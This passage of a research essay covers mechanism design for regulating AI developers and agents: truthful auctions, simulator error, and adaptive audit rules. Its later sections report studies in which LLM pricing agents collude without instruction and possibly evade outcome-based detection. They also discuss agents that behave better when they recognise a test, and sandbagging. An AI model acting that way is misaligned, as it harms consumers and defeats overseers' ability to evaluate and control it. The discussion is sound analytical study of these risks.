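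The guarantee can be much weaker in other auctions. Suppose a seller has ten items, and each of ten small bidders wants a different one and values it at 1. Two large bidders each want all ten items and value the full set at 1. The seller accepts the bids with the highest total and charges the winners what they bid. If both large bidders bid 1 and the small ones bid 0, nobody can gain by changing only their own bid. Welfare is then 1, although it would be 10 if the small bidders won.

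Hartline shows that a different rule raises the guarantee for equilibria without uncertainty from 10% to 32%. The seller divides each bid by the square root of the number of items the bidder wants, then accepts bids from the highest result down while the items last. A bound like this can help a designer choose the form of a rule before using a search to set its numbers.

Some of these bounds also cover approximate equilibria. In a first-price auction without uncertainty, if every bidder gets at least 95% of what its best bid would earn, welfare is at least 95% of the maximum. But the designer has to know that bidders do get at least 95%, and an undiscovered deviation could mean that they don't. The bounds above apply to welfare in auctions and don't cover the harm from undisclosed flaws, so a regulator would need to prove a separate bound for its audit rule.

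A designer who prefers to search can also consider only rules with a single equilibrium, which is better than trusting whichever equilibrium the solver returns. *Sample Complexity for Non-Truthful Mechanisms* (2016) does this for auctions of ranked positions, such as advertising slots, where bidders' values come independently from the same distribution. Each auction in the family it uses has only one equilibrium, which ranks bidders by value, so the designer can use past bids to adjust the parameters without worrying about which equilibrium will follow.

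### When participants know more than the designer

The usual construction of a truthful mechanism requires the designer to know the prior. If only the participants know it, a non-truthful mechanism can do better, because their strategies reflect what they know. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, introduced the *revelation gap* to measure this difference. In Hartline's version, it is the share of the best possible guarantee that a designer loses by considering only truthful mechanisms, from 0 (nothing is lost) to 1 (no truthful mechanism can guarantee anything).

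The gap is 1 for trade between a single buyer and a single seller if the mechanism may not run at a loss. One untruthful rule tosses a coin and lets the winner make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This achieves at least half of the gains from the best mechanism designed for the actual prior. A truthful rule that works for every prior can't adapt its price to the item. If it sets the price at random, a seller with a cost of $5.00 and a buyer with a value of $5.01 will almost never trade. However the designer chooses the random prices, there are pairs of values that make the chance of trade as small as one likes.

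Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, found a gap for revenue too. Suppose a seller's only information about demand is one number drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's value. The seller offers the item at 0.824 times this number, but the buyer must accept or refuse before seeing the number. A buyer who knows the distribution accepts if their value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average.

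If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer accepts at values above 0.412, and the seller earns about 0.242 on average. If the seller knew the distribution, it could earn at most 0.25. Using the number as the price would earn it 0.167. For a broad class of distributions, the untruthful rule guarantees at least 77% of the best revenue, while no truthful rule can guarantee more than about 65%.

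The gap may be small in other settings. When bidders have a fixed budget that everyone knows, Feng and Hartline showed only that truthful auctions lose at least 1% and at most 63% of the best guarantee.

These results favour indirect rules for a regulator that doesn't know developers' costs. They give less support to the black-box search described earlier, which also needs a prior to predict how participants will play. A designer who knows the prior well enough to run the search can usually write the truthful equivalent of the rule it finds. The results also require participants to know the prior and respond to it correctly, which not all of them will do.

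### People in truthful mechanisms

People often misreport even when telling the truth is their best choice. In one set of second-price auction experiments that Shah and colleagues cite, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% were equal to it. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 American medical students who had just used a truthful mechanism to apply for their first jobs. In this mechanism, *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply in order of preference while each hospital provisionally keeps its best applicants so far. The students played a simulated match for gift cards. Their best strategy was to rank five hospitals by the value of their cards, but 23% submitted a different ranking.

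Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of the difference arose because the experiment randomly gave some students low test scores, which reduced their earnings and made them more likely to misreport. But misreporting was also more common among students who did worse on a reasoning test. Less sophisticated students still lost out, which weakens one argument economists have made for truthful mechanisms, that they "level the playing field" between sophisticated and unsophisticated applicants.

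Many misreports have no consequences, however. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites two studies in which only 1–20% and 2–8% of obvious misreports left the applicant worse off. It also suggests that some applicants deliberately misreport to avoid disappointment. If so, the mechanism fails because the designer's model of their preferences is incomplete, and better instructions would not help.

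The form of a truthful mechanism also affects how much people err. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a participant could depart from the honest plan, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. An auction with a rising price has this property. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the price is 6. Leaving now gains nothing, and staying until the price reaches 10 gains nothing at worst. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder has to compare bids across many possible cases to see that honesty is best. On Shah and colleagues' scale, people's error was 9.3% with sealed bids and 3.5% with a rising price that ends in the same result.

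This evidence supports honesty but not direct reports. Bidders in a rising-price auction never state their values, yet they play more honestly than bidders who must state theirs. Such a rule doesn't always exist, though. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that there is none for stable matching in general, the kind of matching that deferred acceptance produces.

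### Language models in truthful mechanisms

Language models report truthfully more often than people in some of these mechanisms. In the experiments in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents reported truthfully 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, a truthful mechanism, compared with about 55% for people. Under EADA, which isn't truthful, the rates were 87% for agents and about 70% for people. Theory predicts more truthful reports under the truthful mechanism, which was the case for the agents but not for people. But under another truthful mechanism, in which participants trade their priorities, one of the two models usually reported truthfully only 70–90% of the time, less often than under EADA.

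Whether bids are truthful can depend on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran the same truthful auction 30 times with each of two models. The winning bid equalled the bidder's true value in all 30 runs with one model, but in only one run with the other. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models. An auctioneer who cares only about who gets the item would have lost nothing through the false bids, but one who used the bids as data on the bidders' values would have been misled.

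In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions with values up to $49. All four bid too little, by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. When the auction used a rising price instead, the average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. In a matching task, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, but only 0.2% after reading that a rejection moves an application on to the next choice. A regulator whose rule already makes honesty the best choice can therefore get more honest reports by explaining why honesty is safe. Asking the models to think about their opponents generally made their choices worse.

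Zhu and colleagues also tested more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded), which bid almost perfectly, with an average error of about three cents. But when they reworded the rule to describe the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many cases it had mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and correctly worked out the best bid for that. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A truthful rule therefore still needs testing with the agents that will use it and the exact wording they will read.

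Capable models also make strategising easier. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's bids in first-price auctions were within 0.1% of the equilibrium on average, on the same scale as before. This strengthens the case for untruthful rules, at least when every participant has such a model. The much smaller Llama-3-8B was off by 38% in first-price auctions, so a participant that relied on it would have been at a disadvantage. A truthful rule would not have protected that participant, because the same model was off by 55% in second-price auctions.

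## Whether simulated participants predict real developers and AI agents

A search ranks rules by how simulated participants behave under them. These participants may play an equilibrium, follow fixed formulas, imitate recorded behaviour or respond as a language model would. All of these models of behaviour are wrong in places, and searching makes their errors matter more.

### How a search magnifies a simulator's errors

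Suppose a regulator has one familiar rule that scores 60 points, both in the simulator and in reality, and ten unfamiliar rules that would each really score 50. The simulator predicts participants' responses to the unfamiliar rules incorrectly, so each rule's simulated score is independently equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 too low. These errors average zero, but the search will pick an overrated rule if there is one. The chance that at least one of the ten is overrated is 99.9%. When that happens, the regulator expects 65 points but gets 50, which is 10 fewer than the familiar rule would have scored. With only one unfamiliar rule, the regulator would make this mistake half the time.

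Because the error lies in the simulated behaviour, testing the winning rule on fresh random types would give 65 again.

A wider search can be worthwhile if the simulator is equally unreliable about every rule. If true scores are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's errors have the same spread around zero, the best-looking of 100 rules scores about 85 in the simulator and 68 in reality. The best-looking of 10,000 scores about 104 in the simulator and 77 in reality. The wider search finds a better rule, but the simulator's score for it is further above the true one. A wider search can do harm when the simulator is less reliable about unusual rules. This is likely, because designers fit simulators to behaviour under existing rules.

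One safeguard is to keep some participants' data out of the search. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses people's estimates of house prices before and after they saw an AI's prediction. It splits the participants into four separate groups: 197 to train the simulator, 66 to check it, 87 to train the rule and 87 for the final evaluation. Testing the rule on new people can expose one that works only for those it was fitted to. A regulator with five large developers would have only about one in each group, too few for a reliable test.

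### Learned rules tested on real people

*The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning to set tax rates in a simulated economy where four workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The workers also learned by trial and error, so they adapted to the taxes. The score was equality multiplied by productivity, and the learned policy scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, which is standard in tax theory. The workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next.

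The researchers then recruited people in the United States through an online marketplace to play a version of the game in groups of four, paying them $11.26 on average for about half an hour. The participants played under a fixed tax schedule taken from the simulations, whereas the policy with the 16% gain could change its rates every period. In 51 rounds with 58 people, the fixed schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on the original score. In another 60 rounds with 51 people, it did significantly better than every alternative on a measure that gives more weight to the poorest. The fixed schedule had also only roughly matched the Saez schedule in simulation, so the result on the original score doesn't mean that the 16% gain disappeared with real people.

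The human participants differed from the simulated workers in other ways. They earned so much less that the researchers had to cut the income thresholds to a third, or the higher tax brackets would have gone largely unused. They also blocked each other's access to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers think people did this partly because trading had been switched off for lack of a usable interface.

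In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether it matters how the designer models participants. In their game, one of four players receives ten coins each round and the other three each receive ten or fewer. Each player chooses how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players.

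New participants played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. The learned rule won 66% of votes against equal shares and 61% against a rule that pays people in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5% against a rule that rewards people for the fraction of their own coins they contribute, though the two were statistically tied in the most unequal version of the game.

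The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer ones, who are a majority. With real participants, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the group earned less. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular. Assuming rational play therefore did harm only when starting amounts were unequal, and the simulation with rational players did not predict that harm. Large AI developers may be closer to rational players than these participants were, but no one has records of thousands of developers to check this.

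A later experiment offers the best evidence that a simulator can predict responses to a new rule. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studied a common pool that can run out. Each round, a rule divides units from the pool among four players, who decide how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, and the pool can hold at most 200 units. Players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under the best of three simple rules, and the results closely matched the simulation.

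The researchers then wrote a formula that imitates the learned rule. It divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, where w = (R/200)²² and R is the number of units in the pool. About 10% of the pool is divided equally when it holds 180 units, and all of it when it holds 200. The simulated players correctly predicted how people would do under this formula, although their training data included no games played under it. People earned about as much as under the learned rule and preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

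This success came under favourable conditions, because the simulator had learned from several hundred games under a range of related rules and the game itself did not change. Behaviour also shifted with experience, so a simulator trained only on beginners could mispredict experienced players. Over three consecutive games, total earnings rose under a retrained version of the learned rule and fell under the proportional one. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case of overlapping local pools, including whether learned rules can again be reduced to simpler ones.

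### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as participants. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400. Auction formats had roughly the same order of difficulty for three large models without extended reasoning as for people. GPT-4o's order for five formats matched the human order on eight of the ten possible pairs, a rank correlation of 0.60. In a marketplace modelled on eBay, 63% of decisive bids came in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, compared with 7% when a late bid extended it. People on real auction sites also bid late more often when the end was fixed.

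The models' errors differed from people's in size, and often in direction. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, but most of the models that made mistakes bid too little. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly, so its bids did not show which formats people find difficult. A model that plays better can therefore be less useful for predicting people's behavior. Shah and colleagues recommend using language models to rank auction formats but not to predict how far people will deviate from theory. Rankings are less useful for setting an audit rate. A search might compare rates of 0.45 and 0.5, which are much more alike than two auction formats, and the regulator needs to know how many developers will report under each.

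Simulated people may also be too alike. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a study of several games in which a language model's answer was, on average, more typical of people than a random person's answer. Language models are therefore informative about typical behaviour but much less informative about how people differ. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeats nine operations-management experiments with language models, makes the same distinction in its title.

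The missing variety matters for the audit model from the earlier section, where reporting costs range from 0 to 1. Suppose every simulated developer instead has the average cost of 0.5, and the regulator can set a fine of 1. At an audit rate of 0.5, a developer who stays silent pays an average fine of 0.5, so the simulation predicts that every developer will report and the loss will be 0.5. With the true range of costs, only half of developers report and the loss is 1.

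Giving each simulated participant a different background is an unreliable fix. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a study in which the same descriptions of people produced different patterns of answers in different models. Only one of the models tested reproduced the expected result that the wording of a question affects economists less than other people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that researchers sometimes validate simulations by asking people to tell human answers from a model's. But an answer that passes for human is weak evidence about how someone would respond to a fine they have never faced.

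### Collusion among AI agents

In the auctions that the 2007 search produced, participants act only once. Companies and their AI agents often interact repeatedly, which can sustain behaviour that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with the first experiments on whether language models that set prices will start to collude without being told to.

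Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that AI agents can collude, and examined what prevents it. The sellers were copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and each saw its own past prices, sales and profits. "Patient" sellers were told to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
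| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The agents came within 5% of the equilibrium price in a one-round version, so a one-round test would have missed the collusion. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely reduced prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The number of sellers matters for AI oversight because there are few frontier developers. If two or three of them could gain by keeping quiet about a shared flaw, a simulator that treats each report as a one-off decision might wrongly predict that they would disclose it.

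Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a company sets up its agent can determine whether prices stay high. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that received summaries and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore misjudge what the agent would do.

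Bichler and colleagues also ran standard learning algorithms against each other. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that often kept prices high, 20 ended at competitive prices. A designer who filled a simulator with these algorithms would conclude that prices stay competitive without intervention, which would be wrong for some language-model agents in the same market.

### Why AI oversight is hard to simulate

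There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to estimate the distribution of types that a search needs. If it studied five developers and found that none would conceal a flaw under a given rule, the share of developers that would conceal one could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Even that figure assumes the five are a random sample, when in fact they are most of the population. The regulator would learn more by studying each company closely than by estimating a distribution, but the companies know this and can influence what it learns.

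Capabilities also change faster than rules, so a simulator fitted to today's developers will be out of date by the time the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. Even a modest change can make a prediction wrong. In the earlier audit model, all reporting stopped when costs were 0.25 higher than assumed.

AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Tian lists awareness of evaluation and strategic underperformance among the reasons to treat AI agents as strategic. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of simulated situations as tests and always obeys the rule in those, but breaks it 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real. It will break the rule in 2% of simulated runs but 10% of the time in deployment. A search makes this worse by favouring whichever rules make the simulation easiest to recognise. The sandbagging theorem in the earlier section covers models that hide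 their capabilities to obtain looser limits, but not models that merely behave better in tests.

Searches normally assume, as Tian's theory does, that the regulator will follow the rule. Developers may doubt this, especially if enforcing the rule would delay a popular product. In the audit model, when the audit rate and the fine are both 0.5, the expected fine for silence is 0.25 and 25% of developers report. If developers believe there is only a 60% chance that the regulator will collect a fine it is owed, the fine they expect falls to 0.15 and only 15% report. The loss then rises from 1.25 to 1.35, even if the regulator carries out every audit.

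The search also requires an estimate of the harm to be prevented. The audit model assumes that an undiscovered flaw does harm of 2, which makes 0.5 the best audit rate. The best rate would be 0.3 if the harm were 1, and 0.75 if it were 4. At 8 or more, the best policy is to audit every silent developer. Estimates of the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened could easily differ by more than a factor of eight, so the choice of estimate may matter more than the search itself.

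### Running agents under the actual rule

AI agents have an advantage over developers as subjects because researchers can run them many times under the rule itself. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of agents that decided how much of several products to make. Without a rule, the agents colluded severely in 50% of 90 runs, for example by dividing the products between them. Banning collusion in their instructions had no reliable effect. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%, or five runs, under a published schedule of sanctions that software enforced whenever market outcomes showed signs of collusion.

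The experiment needed no simulated stand-ins, because its subjects were the kind of agents the rule would govern. The estimate is also easy to make more precise by adding runs. Five cases in 90 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 12%, but about 3,000 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. However, both the enforcement software and the measure of collusion relied on market outcomes, so agents that found a less visible way to collude might have gone undetected by both.

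Such tests predict an agent's behaviour in deployment only if the model, the wording of the rule and the agent's set-up stay the same, and if the agent does not act differently because it is being tested. The company that owns the agent is also a participant, and it can switch models or rewrite the agent's instructions after the rule comes into force. Rerunning the old agent will not show how the company will respond, so the regulator still has to predict the behaviour of a few firms with little field data.

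### Guarding against a wrong model of behaviour

The most direct remedy is to score each rule by its worst result across several models of behaviour. In the example with ten unfamiliar rules, a regulator using a single simulator almost always made a bad choice. If the regulator uses the lower score from two simulators with independent errors, the chance of a bad choice is still 94%. With the lowest score from five, it falls to 27%. But simulators built by the same team or based on the same language model will share many errors, so adding more of them helps much less.

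Preparing for the worst can also be expensive. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who label pictures as cats or tigers. Looking at a picture costs each of them 0.1, and each is right 90% of the time. Nobody else knows the right answer, so the designer pays them when their labels agree and fines them when they don't. The cheapest scheme that makes honest work worthwhile sets both the payment and the fine at about 0.16, so each person earns 0.1 on average, just enough to cover the cost of looking. But if they are right only 80% of the time, they would earn less than 0.06 and would not look. Raising the payment and the fine to 1 keeps them honest at any accuracy above about 66%, but at 90% accuracy it costs the designer 0.64 per person, more than six times as much.

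A second remedy is to give simulated participants more strategies. Wellman and colleagues describe PSRO, in which a computer solves the game with a few strategies, trains a new strategy that does well against that solution, adds it to the set and repeats. This would find strategies such as a developer combining two existing ones, or workers shifting income between tax periods. However, it can find only strategies that the simulator allows and that pay off within it. In the tax experiment, human players blocked each other's paths, which often made everyone worse off, and a search for profitable strategies may never produce such behaviour.

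Designers can also attack a candidate rule by searching for the response that benefits a participant most. This counters a bias described by Wang and colleagues, in which testing against fixed participants favours rules that merely move the gaming elsewhere. But a larger search needs more thorough attacks. Suppose every rule has a loophole and each independent attempt to find it succeeds half the time. Ten attempts will miss the loophole in about one rule in 1,000. A search that tries 10,000 rules will then leave about ten with undiscovered loopholes, and those rules will look best. Another 20 attempts on each of the ten would almost certainly find all their loopholes. It therefore makes sense to save much of the effort for the finalists, and to attack them with different methods from those used in the search, since repeated attempts by the same program are rarely independent.

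### Rules that adapt as reports arrive

A designer can start with a cautious rule and adjust it instead of predicting behaviour in advance. Han and colleagues developed such a method for tasks like the picture labelling. During a warm-up period, an outside expert supplies the right answers, so the designer can pay people for being correct. The designer uses these people's reports to estimate how often their labels agree, then pays for agreement instead, with a safety margin large enough to keep them honest even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. As more reports arrive, the estimate improves and the margin shrinks.

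With high probability, honest work remains everyone's best choice in every round. The designer's total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds about doubles it. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive method that keeps participants honest can do substantially better in general.

In 1,000 simulations of the method, each with three participants and a million rounds, honesty was the best choice every time. The simulated participants were programmed to be honest, and the researchers calculated whether lying would have benefited them. The test therefore confirms the mathematics but does not show how real participants would behave.

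The conditions in these simulations are far from those of disclosure by AI developers. The warm-up took about 100,000 rounds, which would last 10,000 years at ten reported flaws a year. The method also assumes that participants care only about the current round. A developer with a reporting cost of 0.2 gains 0.05 by reporting when silence costs 0.25, but it will stay silent if it expects its report to bring stricter rules that later cost it more than 0.05.

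Adaptation also strengthens the case for truthful reports. Han and colleagues prove that reports are as useful as possible for later decisions only if participants answer honestly or disguise their answers with a fixed code that the designer could reverse. The audit rule doesn't meet this condition because the designer can't tell the silent developers apart.

The method suits AI agents better. An agent that handles several thousand similar tasks a day could finish the warm-up within weeks, and one that keeps no memory between tasks has less reason to lie early on to gain in later rounds. But the designer would need an independent way to check the early answers. The warm-up would also have to restart if a new version of the model changed the agent's accuracy by more than the safety margin allows.
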